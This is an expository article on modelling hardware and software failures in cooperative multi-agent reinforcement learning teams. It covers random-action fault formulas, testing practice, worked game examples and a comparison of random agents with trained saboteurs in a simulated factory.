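# Random-action agents as a model of hardware and software failure in cooperative multi-agent systems

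## What a random-action failure is and how it is simulated

A cooperative multi-agent system is a team of agents, such as robots or software controllers, that work towards a shared goal. For example, four robots might carry parts between the machines of a factory. Suppose one robot's controller fails but its motors still run, so that it turns, stops and drives off regardless of where the parts should go. The factory may lose less than a quarter of its transport if the other three robots have time to spare, or much more, because the failed robot can block an aisle or drop its end of a load that takes two to lift. A tester wants to know the size of this loss before the robots go into service, and how it changes when two controllers fail or when one fails only now and then.

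To simulate a random-action failure in a team of four robots, a tester replaces one robot's actions with random picks from everything it could do, leaves the other three unchanged, and measures how far the team's performance falls. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn by trial and error from rewards, have used such random agents since about 2020 as a stand-in for broken hardware and software. *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) lists hardware failures, software flaws and malicious attacks as reasons why any member of a team may fail. A follow-up from the same group, *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021), adds updates, which can change an agent's behaviour even though nothing has broken.

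### The team and its reward

The usual mathematical description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP:

$$\mathcal{G} = \langle N, S, A, P, r, Z, O, \gamma \rangle$$

$N$ is the set of agents and $S$ is the set of possible world states. At each step, every agent receives an observation in $Z$. The function $O$ derives this observation from the state, and it usually covers only part of the state. For example, a robot may see only the aisle in front of it. Agent $i$ then picks an action from its own action set $A_i$, and the actions of all agents together form the joint action, an element of $A$. Given the current state and the joint action, $P$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and $r$ gives the team reward, a single number that all agents share. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count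 for less.

A policy $\pi_i$ is the rule agent $i$ uses to choose its action from what it has observed so far, and the joint policy $\pi$ is the set of all agents' policies. The return is the sum of the team rewards over an episode (one complete run of the task), with the reward $r_t$ at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Training searches for the joint policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of an immediate one. Testers often report the undiscounted sum instead, so a part delivered late in the shift counts as much as one delivered early. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) reports returns this way.

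One example of a cooperative task is Lumberjacks, a small game used in *Towards Self-Adaptive Resilient Swarms Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2024). Six agents move around a map and cut trees. Each tree has a level, which is the number of agents who must be there at the same time to cut it, so an agent alone at a level-two tree achieves nothing. The team receives a single reward, which adds 5 points per agent for each tree cut and subtracts 0.01 points per agent for each step. The episode ends when the last tree is cut or after 100 steps.

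During training, each agent looks for the policy that earns the highest reward given the policies of all the others, which Phan and colleagues call a best response. As long as the others are reliable, the best response is to rely on them. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* that a standard training arrangement strengthens this reliance. The learning algorithm has information about the whole team during training, but afterward each agent has only its own observations. It often cannot see what its teammates are doing, so its policy relies on what they usually do.

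Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, built a very small example of this. Two agents on a 10 × 10 grid had 20 steps to touch two buttons. Zhao and colleagues trained them with QMIX, a widely used MARL algorithm that scores each agent's actions separately and combines the scores into an estimate of the team's return. Each agent learned the shortest path to the button nearer to it. In the test, one agent stood still for the whole episode. The other touched its own button and then wandered without going for the second one. It observed only its own position, so it could not tell that its partner had failed. The experiment used a single layout with fixed start positions, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs.

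A faulty agent's actions can also disrupt its teammates, so the team can lose more than that agent's own contribution. In the same paper's battles in the computer game StarCraft II, where faulty units took random actions, one soldier that moved at random caused a neighbour to stop acting sensibly, probably because the neighbour's observations no longer resembled those from its training.

### The fault formula

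Let $u$ be the uniform distribution over the action set, which gives each of the $|A_i|$ actions the probability $1/|A_i|$. A faulty agent then follows the policy

$$\tilde{\pi}_i = \varepsilon\, u + (1-\varepsilon)\, \pi_i$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the fault probability. At each step the simulator replaces the agent's intended action with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise lets it through. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the failure is permanent. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the fault in this form, with a general faulty policy in the place of $u$, and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 when all agents are faulty and to 0.2 when only one is.

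A random draw sometimes lands on the action that the agent intended anyway. The intended action therefore goes through with probability

$$1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A_i|}$$

With five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent takes its intended action with probability 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92 and each of the other four with probability 0.02. It therefore does something unintended in 8 per cent of steps, although it chooses at random in 10 per cent. Even a permanently failed agent takes the intended action one time in five, or half the time if it has only two actions, such as "signal on" and "signal off". The same $\varepsilon$ is thus a milder fault when agents have fewer actions.

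The number of replaced actions also depends on team size. In a team of four where every agent has $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the simulator replaces an average of 0.4 actions per step, and at least one action in 34 per cent of steps ($1 - 0.9^4$). If only one agent is faulty, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the average is 0.2 actions per step. In a team of $N$ agents, the "small" fault on all of them therefore replaces $N/2$ times as many actions as the "large" fault on one. This ratio is 19 in the largest task that Li and colleagues tested, a simulated power network with 38 agents.

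Under the formula, whether an action is random is drawn independently at each step, so the faults are scattered. Over 100 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a robot makes about ten random moves and mostly has time to correct one before the next. A controller that fails for ten consecutive steps produces the same number of random moves, but the robot can't correct any of them until the failure ends, and by then it may be in the wrong aisle. Zhao and colleagues instead draw before each episode whether each agent has failed, with a probability they call the crash rate, and a failed agent stays failed until the episode ends. At a crash rate of 0.1, a given agent is faulty throughout one episode in ten and works normally in the rest. All three patterns replace a tenth of the agent's actions in the long run, but there is no reason to expect them to reduce the return by the same amount.

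Where actions are numbers on a scale, such as a motor command between −1 and 1, $u$ becomes the uniform density over the permitted range. A random draw then almost never hits the intended value exactly, so the intended action goes through with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. Draws close to the intended value do little damage, though, and severity now depends partly on the range, since a wider range allows more extreme commands at the same $\varepsilon$. Draws between −1 and 1 also average zero, so a heavy machine that responds slowly may behave under permanent random commands rather like one whose motor has lost power, except that it shakes. The formula mixes probabilities rather than commands, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the robot executes a fully random command one time in ten. Code that instead adds a tenth of a random command to nine tenths of the intended one simulates a constant tremor,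 which is a different and usually milder fault.

Many tasks also have actions that are unavailable at certain moments. For example, a StarCraft unit cannot attack an enemy out of range. Gross and colleagues define the available actions in a state as those for which the environment has a next state. If the tester draws only from these, the action count in the formula shrinks. With two actions available and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent takes the intended action with probability 0.95, and with only one available, the fault has no effect. The tester can instead draw from the full list and replace every invalid pick with a default action. Gross and colleagues do this with the trained agents' own choices, where agents with action sets of different sizes share one neural network. Applying this rule to random draws would make the default action more likely than the others. An agent with three valid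 actions on a list of five would take the default, such as standing still, three times in five.

### Running the test

The test starts with ordinary training, in which every agent works. Pina and colleagues, for example, trained their six lumberjacks with QMIX for two million steps. The tester then freezes the policies so that the result measures only what the team can cope with, and not how fast it can relearn. The choice of which copy of the policies to freeze affects the result. Li and colleagues use the copy from the last round of training by default. Mguni and colleagues evaluate the team every 10,000 steps, with the fault present, and report the copy with the best average return, which tends to inflate the result because some of that copy's lead is luck.

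The simulation must also specify which agents fail, because when team members do different jobs, the effect of a failure depends on who fails. Phan and colleagues draw the failing agents at random before every episode, so the average covers many combinations (there are 15 possible pairs when two of six agents fail). Choosing the same agent every time gives a less variable result, but it applies only to that agent.

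A few lines of code between the faulty agent's policy and the environment simulate the fault. They receive the agent's intended action and pass on either that action or a random one. The healthy agents' policies and the rules of the game do not change.

The tester then runs many episodes and compares their average return with the fault-free average. Pina and colleagues ran 100 episodes and made one agent act at random after the 50th, so the first half served as the comparison. The reward dropped substantially after the change, both in this test and when they repeated it with two random agents.

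Fifty or a hundred episodes are enough to detect only a large drop in performance. Zhao and colleagues tested each model in 128 battles, which gives a win rate near 50 per cent a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. The win rates with and without the fault must then differ by about 12 points to exceed two standard errors of the difference. Running both conditions from the same starting positions helps, because hard starts then affect both equally. More episodes cannot make up for having trained only one team, because another random seed may produce policies that rely on each other in different ways. Zhao and colleagues trained with five seeds, as did Li and colleagues, while Mguni and colleagues used three.

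A percentage loss in return means little when returns can be negative or their zero point is arbitrary, as in games that subtract a point for every step. One alternative is to count failed episodes. Gross and colleagues call an episode a failure when its return falls below a threshold taken from normal runs, either the mean minus two standard deviations or a low quantile. They use the threshold to find episodes in which unperturbed agents fail to coordinate, but it works equally well for injected faults if the tester subtracts the failures that occur without them. Averages can also hide the effect of a fault. With eight agents and a crash rate of 0.1, 43 per cent of episodes contain no faulty agent, and their good results raise the mean. For their StarCraft tests, Mguni and colleagues therefore also report the win rate over only the episodes with at least one fault.

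Two tests are comparable only if they agree on a handful of settings, and published ones seldom do.

| Test | Who fails | How often | For how long | Faults in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, StarCraft | Each agent by chance, number varies | Every step, once failed | Whole episode | With and without |
| Pina and colleagues | One of six, then two of six | Every step | From episode 51 to episode 100 | With and without |
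| Li and colleagues | All agents, or one | 0.1 per step for all, 0.2 for one | Single steps | None |
| Mguni and colleagues | One fixed agent, one redrawn at each step, or several | 0.1 to 0.6 per step in the main tests | Single steps | Yes, with the same or different faults |

The probabilities in the third column do not all measure the same thing. Where Mguni and colleagues redraw the faulty agent at each step, their figure is the chance that some agent fails. If that figure is 0.2 for a team of eight and each agent is equally likely to be drawn, each agent's $\varepsilon$ is only 0.025.

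The tester also chooses whether the healthy agents can tell who has failed. In the button game they cannot, and Phan and colleagues rule it out on purpose so that the healthy agents have to learn not to trust every teammate blindly. A tester could add a warning flag to the observations, but a team that never met a fault in training could not have learned what the flag means. If faults did occur in training, the tester should report whether they were of the same kind and frequency as those in the test, because good results under a familiar fault may be poor evidence of how the team would handle an unfamiliar one.

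Finally, the tester should say whether the measurement covers the time during the fault or after it. Robustness usually means the return that the team keeps while the fault is present, and resilience means the team's recovery once the fault has ended. However, the papers by Phan and colleagues and by Pina and colleagues use "resilience" for the return during the fault.

### Faults that look similar

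*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts robustness tests by whether the tester disturbs the state that agents perceive, their actions or their reward. A random-action failure disturbs actions. With observation noise, the tester instead adds random errors, often from a Gaussian distribution, to the state an agent perceives. The agent's own policy still picks the action, which may well be unchanged.

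Exploration noise can follow the same formula as a random-action failure. Many algorithms make agents occasionally act at random during training to discover better actions, and testers normally switch this off before evaluation. "Fault-free" training therefore already includes some random teammates. MADDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, keeps adding noise until training ends, and Li and colleagues attribute its better performance under action faults to this.

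A crash is a fault after which an agent stops working, but papers differ on what the agent does next. In Zhao and colleagues' work, crashed agents stay still in the grid world and act at random in StarCraft. The difference matters because a motionless partner never reaches the second button, while a randomly moving one might reach it by chance or get in the way.

In a stuck fault, an agent or a single actuator repeats one output. A robot stuck on "turn left" circles on the spot, and its teammates could in principle learn to predict it, whereas a random agent's past actions don't help predict its next one.

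A worst-case agent takes the actions that lower the team's reward most. Li and colleagues build a greedy version, which picks the action with the lowest estimated value at each step, and a learned version, which they train to lower the team's reward. Distributed computing has a broader term, the Byzantine fault, for a failure in which a component may behave in any way. Random agents and worst-case agents are both special cases.

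### Why testers choose random actions

The first advantage of a random agent is that it needs no training, only a list of actions and a random number generator. A learned worst-case agent needs its own training run, and Phan and colleagues objected in 2020 that the existing adversarial methods for finding flaws were tailored to one system and had to start from scratch with the next. A random agent is also the same for every team, so two algorithms can be compared under an equal fault, whereas a learned attacker may have trained better against one of them.

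Random actions also require no access to the team's policies. The greedy worst-case agent of Li and colleagues needs the estimated value of each action or, failing that, the probability that the policy assigns to each action. A tester who cannot look inside a purchased control system has neither, but can still overwrite one robot's commands with random ones.

The last reason is that broken machines have no aim, so an attacker who always finds the most damaging move may be a poor model of them. Li and colleagues justify random policies by noting that an agent may fall back on random actions because of actuator errors, scarce computing power, communication failures or power fluctuations. They call the random agent a baseline, and Mguni and colleagues call it a "noise baseline" alongside their worst-case fault. This reasoning is a better case for modeling failure without intent than for drawing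 actions uniformly at random. Mguni and colleagues' own examples of faults without strategy are stuck actuators, corrupted control modules and controllers that fail only in certain states. A stuck actuator is far from random because its output stays the same.

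## Expected loss in small teams, worked out by hand

In a game with few agents and few actions, a tester can calculate the expected loss from a random agent exactly, without training or simulation. The two games below each last one round, and their figures follow by arithmetic from the payoffs and the fault formula.

### A team that needs enough right actions

Four agents each choose one of five actions at the same time. One action is right, and every healthy agent chooses it. The team earns 1 if at least $k$ agents choose the right action and 0 otherwise, like a team of robots that can lift a crate only if enough of them lift together.

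Suppose first that $k = 4$. If one agent acts at random, the other three are still right, so the reward depends on the random agent's pick, which is right one time in five. The expected reward falls from 1 to 0.2. With two random agents, both have to be right, which happens with probability 0.2² = 0.04.

If $k = 3$, one failure costs nothing, because the three healthy agents are enough. With two failures the team needs at least one lucky pick out of two, and the expected reward is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With three failures, the one healthy agent needs two lucky picks out of three, which gives 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. In general, when $m$ of the four agents are random, the team needs $k - 4 + m$ of them to be right, and its expected reward is

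$$\sum_{i=\max(0,\,k-4+m)}^{m}\binom{m}{i}\,0.2^{\,i}\;0.8^{\,m-i}$$

Reliability engineers use the same sum for redundant parts. In the NASA note *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, Adams gives the sum as the probability that at least $k$ of $n$ parts work.

| Random agents | $k = 4$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 1$ | A quarter point per right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
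| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.104 | 0.488 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.181 | 0.590 | 0.2 |

Redundancy, the number of members a team can lose and still do its task, is $4 - k$ in this game. The reward stays at 1 until the number of failures exceeds the redundancy, then drops steeply. With one failed agent, a team that could lose three members therefore gets the same reward as a team that could lose only one. To distinguish them, the tester has to add failures until the reward drops.

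The last column of the table shows a different reward, to which each agent contributes separately. The loss then grows linearly with the number of failed agents, so a test with one failure is enough to predict the rest. Fiscko, Kar and Sinopoli (2023), in *Model-Free Learning and Optimal Policy Design in Multi-Agent MDPs*, assume a reward that is a sum of individual rewards for teams whose members may drop out. A team of $N$ agents has $2^N$ combinations of present and missing members. This assumption, together with some conditions on how agents influence each other, lets them replace all the combinations with a single averaged problem. The crate-lifting reward doesn't satisfy the assumption, because the value of one agent's action depends on how many others choose the right action.

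Agents in the crate game are interchangeable, but in a trained team redundancy can depend on which agent fails. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) studied six agents trained to collect apples in the game Harvest. One agent wandered about without picking apples and contributed almost nothing. When they removed it, the team's reward stayed at around 450. The other five contributed about equally, so this result doesn't suggest that the team could do without one of them.

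An idle agent never chooses the right action. With $k = 4$, one idle agent leaves the team with 0, while one random agent leaves it with 0.2. The random agent is the milder fault here because it sometimes picks the right action and its wrong picks do no damage. It would leave the team with 0.5 if there were two actions to choose from and 0.05 if there were twenty.

### Dose and scope

Li and colleagues tested teams in which every agent had a fault probability $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, and teams in which one agent had a fault probability of 0.2. In the crate game with $k = 4$, an agent at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes the right action with probability 0.92, so the team succeeds with probability 0.92⁴ = 0.716. When only one agent is faulty, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the team succeeds with probability 0.84. Faults seem to do more damage when they are spread over the team.

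However, the first test injects twice as many random actions per round as the second. Halving the fault probability of the four agents to 0.05 makes the rates equal and raises the expected reward to 0.96⁴ = 0.849, slightly above 0.84. The difference in rate therefore explains the entire gap. At equal rates, spreading the faults across agents does slightly less harm, because one wrong action already loses the round and a second in the same round has no further effect.

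With $k = 3$, scope has the opposite effect. A single faulty agent causes no loss at any $\varepsilon$. Four faulty agents earn 0.966 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.991 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, because two of them sometimes fail in the same step. Scattered faults therefore hurt a team with redundancy more than the same number of faults in one member, which isn't true of a team without redundancy. Comparing two tests that differ in both dose and scope can't show this, so it would help if testers reported the number of random actions per step alongside $\varepsilon$.

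### The climbing game

In the crate game a wrong action is at worst useless, but it can cause a large loss in the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. One agent chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both receive the payoff in the chosen cell. Researchers still use the game to check whether learning agents find the best cell, as in *QSIM* (2026).

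| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Claus and Boutilier did not study broken agents, so the fault is an addition to their game. Suppose that the column agent is faulty at rate $\varepsilon$ and that the row agent always does what it intends. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the team gets the cell it planned, and otherwise it gets the average of the chosen row. The row averages are −19/3, −17/3 and 5/3. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the same values for a row agent with a uniformly random partner. The expected rewards of the three plans on the diagonal are then

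$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{11 cell:}\quad & 11(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{19}{3}\varepsilon = 11 - \tfrac{52}{3}\varepsilon\\
\text{7 cell:}\quad & 7(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{17}{3}\varepsilon = 7 - \tfrac{38}{3}\varepsilon\\
\text{5 cell:}\quad & 5(1-\varepsilon) + \tfrac{5}{3}\varepsilon = 5 - \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

The 11 cell and the 5 cell are equally good when $6 = 14\varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon = 3/7 \approx 0.43$. Below that rate, the team should aim for 11 and accept an occasional −30. Above it, both agents should switch to their third action, where no mistake by the column agent gives a negative payoff. The 7 cell is never the best plan because its row also contains a −30 and it pays less than the 11 cell when nothing goes wrong.

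At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the plan for the 11-point cell has an expected loss of 5.2 points, leaving 5.8, while the plan for the 5-point cell has an expected loss of 1.0, leaving 4.0. A tester who reports only the loss would recommend the second plan, although the team would expect to score 1.8 points less with it.

The expected loss also depends on which agent fails. If the row agent is faulty, the column averages apply: −19/3, −23/3 and 11/3. The third column is a safer choice than the third row, since a random row agent sometimes lands on the 6. The best plan now switches from the 11 cell to the 6 cell at $\varepsilon = 1/3$. If a permanent failure is known in advance and the healthy agent plays its best response, the team averages 3.67 with a random row agent but only 1.67 with a random column agent. The plan for the 11 cell averages −6.33 in either case, so testing that plan alone would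 not reveal the difference.

Trained agents may settle on a cautious plan without being asked to. At the start of training both agents choose more or less at random, so each in effect has a partner with $\varepsilon = 1$, and the third action looks best to both. Lyu and colleagues trained agents 50 times with each of two methods, one with a separate value estimate for each agent and one with a shared estimate for the team, and both methods converged to the 5 cell. Claus and Boutilier's learners also started there, but the row agent then found the 6 cell, the column agent moved to the 7 cell, and they stayed there. With a faulty column agent at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, that team would score only 3.2 points on average, less than either plan compared above.

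### The price of preparing for the worst case

A worst-case agent picks the action that lowers the team's reward most. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) puts such an adversary into the mixture formula, so that with a fixed probability its action replaces the intended one. The paper covers single agents, but the same replacement works for the column agent in the climbing game.

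If the team follows one fixed plan and the adversary knows it, the adversary answers row 1 with column 2, for a payoff of −30. Against row 3, it can't push the payoff below 0. The plan for the 11 cell then has an expected payoff of $11(1-\varepsilon) - 30\varepsilon = 11 - 41\varepsilon$, and the plan for the 5 cell has an expected payoff of $5 - 5\varepsilon$. They are equal at $\varepsilon = 1/6$, or about 0.17.

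| Plan | No fault | Random column agent | Random row agent | Worst-case column agent | Worst-case row agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cell | 11 | 5.8 | 5.8 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 7 cell | 7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| 6 cell | 6 | 2.5 | 5.3 | −4.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 cell | 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

When $\varepsilon$ is between 1/6 and 3/7, a designer who fears an adversary in the column agent's place should choose the 5 cell, and a designer who expects random faults should choose the 11 cell. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the value used in this table, a team prepared for an adversary earns 4.0 on average instead of 5.8 if the faults turn out to be random, a loss of 31 per cent. If no fault occurs, it earns 5 instead of 11.

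The opposite mistake loses more. A team that expects random faults but meets an adversary scores −1.3, when it could have scored 3.5. Let $p$ be the probability that the fault is adversarial. The plan for the 11 cell then has an expected score of $5.8 - 7.1p$ and the cautious plan $4.0 - 0.5p$, so the cautious plan is better on average only if $p$ is above 3/11, or about 27 per cent. That seems much too high for a warehouse robot with worn gears, but it may not be for a team that outsiders can reach over a network. The same distinction matters when assigning robots to tasks, and *Robust Multi-Agent Task Assignment in Failure-Prone and Adversarial Environments* (Schwartz and Tokekar, 2020) considers both stochastic and adversarial failures.

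Caution can also make sense when faults are random rather than adversarial. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses the climbing game in episodes of 25 rounds. With random faults in the column agent at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the plan for the 11 cell would average 145 points per episode and the plan for the 5 cell 100. But the standard deviations are about 62 and 10 respectively, and 93 per cent of episodes under the first plan would contain at least one −30. If a −30 stands for a collision that wrecks a robot, maximising the average over episodes is the wrong goal, and the cautious plan may be right.

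The calculation assumes that the team carries out the best plan for whichever fault it expects. Real training often falls short of the best plan, and preparing for an adversary can then happen to improve performance. Tessler and colleagues trained single agents to control simulated bodies under adversarial actions and found that performance improved even without disturbances. They suggest that the adversary acts as regularisation, which keeps the policy from fitting its training conditions too closely. The 6 points that a team loses by preparing for an adversary in a fault-free climbing game are therefore not an estimate of the loss in a trained system, where such preparation could even raise the score.

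### Missing contribution and interference

Part of the loss from a random agent is the work it no longer does, and the rest is the work of others that its random actions spoil. A tester can separate the two parts by measuring the expected return $J$ a second time with an idle agent in the same position:

$$J_{\text{healthy}} - J_{\text{random}} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{healthy}} - J_{\text{idle}})}_{\text{missing contribution}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{idle}} - J_{\text{random}})}_{\text{interference}}$$

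In the crate game with $k = 4$ and one permanent failure, the missing contribution is 1 and the interference is −0.2, so the random actions help. Suppose that every wrong action also loses the team $c$ points, perhaps because the robot drops something. The random agent's expected contribution is then $0.2 - 0.8c$, which is worse than an idle agent's 0 when $c$ is above 0.25.

With $k = 3$, an idle agent causes no loss, but a random one causes an expected loss of $0.8c$, all from interference. Spare members can do a failed agent's work but can't undo the damage it causes, so a team with plenty of redundancy may still need a way to switch off a faulty member.

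The climbing game has no idle action, so we assume that a round without the column agent yields 0 points. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the 5.2-point loss under the plan for the 11 cell then consists of 3.3 points of missing contribution and 1.9 points of interference. Under the plan for the 5 cell, the missing contribution is 1.5 points, and the random actions reduce the loss by 0.5 points.

The choice of comparison affects the split. An idle robot may still block an aisle, while an absent one takes up no space. When Fiscko and colleagues remove an agent, its reward disappears and the remaining agents behave as they would on average across the missing agent's former actions. The result still depends on how the missing agent normally behaved, so this comparison can give a different missing contribution from a test with a stopped robot.

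Published tests often measure only the sum of the loss of an agent's useful work and the harm its random actions cause. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) defines an agent's importance by how much the final reward changes when its actions become random. By that measure, a robot parked beside a doorway is important if random movement would make it block the door, even though the team would do just as well without it.

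*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) replaced one, two or three members of a five-agent team in a simulated power system with agents trained elsewhere. Replacing one or two made little difference, while replacing three reduced performance dramatically. Yet a single untrained replacement did much more damage than three trained ones, which suggests that what a replacement does can matter more than how many agents are replaced. The untrained agent probably interfered with its teammates, but the test did not include an idle replacement for comparison, and an untrained neural network does not choose actions uniformly at random.

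Heuillet and colleagues compared idle and random substitutes for missing team members when estimating each agent's Shapley value, which is the agent's average effect on the team reward over many possible subteams. The estimates were lower with random substitutes. Heuillet and colleagues conclude that random substitutes disturb the game more, for example by stripping apple trees that then stop producing.

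The disturbance is plausible, but lower Shapley values are weak evidence for it. Exact Shapley values add up to the reward of the full team minus the reward of a team of only substitutes. The full team earns the same whichever substitute is used, so lower values would mean that an all-random team earns more than an all-idle one. This is presumably because wandering agents pick some apples by chance. Both effects could be present. Comparing the team's reward with one idle member to its reward with one random member would test more directly which effect is larger.

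### What a single round leaves out

Claus and Boutilier largely set aside problems with several connected steps to keep their analysis simple. The timing of faults matters in such problems. In the crate game with $k = 4$ and a tenth of each agent's actions random, however, the average reward per round is 0.716 whether each agent draws a new fault every round or fails for whole episodes at a time.

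But suppose the crate has to stay up for five rounds in a row before the team earns anything. With new draws every round, the team succeeds with probability 0.716⁵, or about 0.19. With whole-episode failures it succeeds with probability 0.66, because 66 per cent of the episodes contain no faulty agent. Whole-episode failures could easily be the more harmful kind in a task where the team has time to repair scattered mistakes.

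Teammates may also adapt, but they can't do so in a single round, or in the 25-round version of the climbing game, where agents receive the same observation at every step. Suppose instead that the row agent sees its partner's last action and switches permanently to row 3 the first time the partner leaves column 1. With a permanently random partner, it would earn about 30 points over the 25 rounds, compared with −158 if it never switched and 42 if it had known about the fault from the start.

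The same rule lowers the team's score when the partner is faulty only 30 per cent of the time. The partner otherwise still chooses column 1, where row 3 scores nothing, so switching to row 3 cuts the team's average from 5.8 points per round to 0.5. To react well, the row agent would have to judge from a few observed actions whether its partner has failed permanently or only makes occasional errors.

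## Random agents against trained saboteurs in a simulated factory

In a task with many steps, a broken agent can get in its teammates' way for as long as it keeps running. In 2020, Phan and colleagues at LMU Munich and Siemens studied this in a simulated factory. They replaced members of trained teams with either random agents or agents trained to sabotage the team, and measured how often the remaining agents still finished their work.

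### The factory

The factory is a 5 × 5 grid of machines with an entry on the left and an exit on the right. Four or eight agents start at the entry, each with a list of four random tasks that require particular types of machine. The tasks are split into two groups, and an agent must finish the first group before starting the second. Phan's 2023 dissertation describes a finished agent as a produced item, so it may help to picture the agents as workpieces that find their own way to the machines.

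At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, join the queue at its current machine or do nothing. A machine processes one agent from its queue per step. The team receives 1 point for each finished task and 1 more when an agent with an empty list reaches the exit, and it loses 0.1 points per step for each agent that has not finished. An agent can therefore earn the team 5 points in total. Episodes end after 50 steps, so the team loses 5 points in penalties for an agent that never finishes.

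Agents travel along two-way conveyor belts, and two agents can occupy the same position only at certain hubs, so a single agent standing in the wrong place can hold up the others. Agents see each other's positions but not each other's tasks, so the others may not be able to tell whether the blocking agent is waiting for a machine or has broken down.

No agent can do another agent's tasks, so a failed agent's tasks remain undone however many healthy agents there are. The factory therefore has no redundancy in the sense used for the crate game, and the experiment measures how much a failed agent hinders the others.

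### Training teams and saboteurs together

Phan and colleagues' Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme (ARTS) trains two policies for every position in the team. The protagonist tries to earn the team reward, and the antagonist receives the same reward with the opposite sign.

Before each training episode, the program assigns antagonists to randomly chosen positions and protagonists to the rest. The antagonist ratio sets the number of antagonists, so at a ratio of 0.5, two of the four agents are antagonists. The program then runs the episode and updates an estimate of how good each joint action is for the protagonists. It adjusts the protagonists that took part towards actions with higher estimates and the antagonists that took part towards actions with lower ones.

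With eight agents and a ratio of 0.5, any one protagonist could face 35 different groups of four saboteurs, far too many to train against separately. ARTS uses random mixing instead, so the protagonist meets a changing sample of these groups over 5,000 episodes.

Phan and colleagues trained teams at ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, where 0 is ordinary training without saboteurs. At each ratio, they used QMIX and a simpler method based on deep Q-networks (DQN), in which each agent learns the value of its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

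They also tried two extreme versions in which a single protagonist faces saboteurs in all the other positions and expects the most damaging response from them. With seven saboteurs and six actions each, there are 6⁷ = 279,936 possible responses. QMixMax avoids checking them all by training the saboteurs with QMIX, in which the group's estimated value never falls when the estimate for one member's action rises. Each saboteur can therefore pick its own best action, which requires comparing only 7 × 6 = 42 values. The other version, Minimax, trains its saboteurs with DQN.

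### The test and its result

Phan and colleagues repeated each training run 50 times. For the tests, they switched off learning, drew 50 teams of protagonists from these runs and paired each team with saboteurs also drawn at random from the training runs. Each pairing played 100 episodes. The saboteurs made up the same share of the team as in their own training. Random agents, which had no training ratio to match, made up half of the team.

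Phan and colleagues measured the completion rate, the share of protagonists that finish all their tasks and reach the exit. They call one minus this rate the flaw probability. They did not use the return because a team with saboteurs almost inevitably earns less than a team without. To compare the replacements, they averaged the flaw probability over six types of trained team: DQN and QMIX, each at ratios of 0 and 0.75, plus Minimax and QMixMax.

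| Replacement agents | Replaced, team of 4 | Flaw probability, team of 4 | Replaced, team of 8 | Flaw probability, team of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | Lowest, at most 0.5 | 4 | Lowest, above 0.5 |
| QMIX, ratio 0.75 | 3 | At most 0.6 | 6 | Above 0.6 |
| DQN, ratio 0.75 | 3 | Above 0.6 | 6 | 0.71 (highest) |
| Minimax | 3 | Above 0.6 | 7 | Above 0.6 |
| QMixMax | 3 | 0.67 (highest) | 7 | Above 0.6 |

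Random agents had the lowest flaw probability at both team sizes, and Phan and colleagues conclude that trained saboteurs reveal flaws more reliably. Each figure comes from 30,000 episodes, so chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain the ranking.

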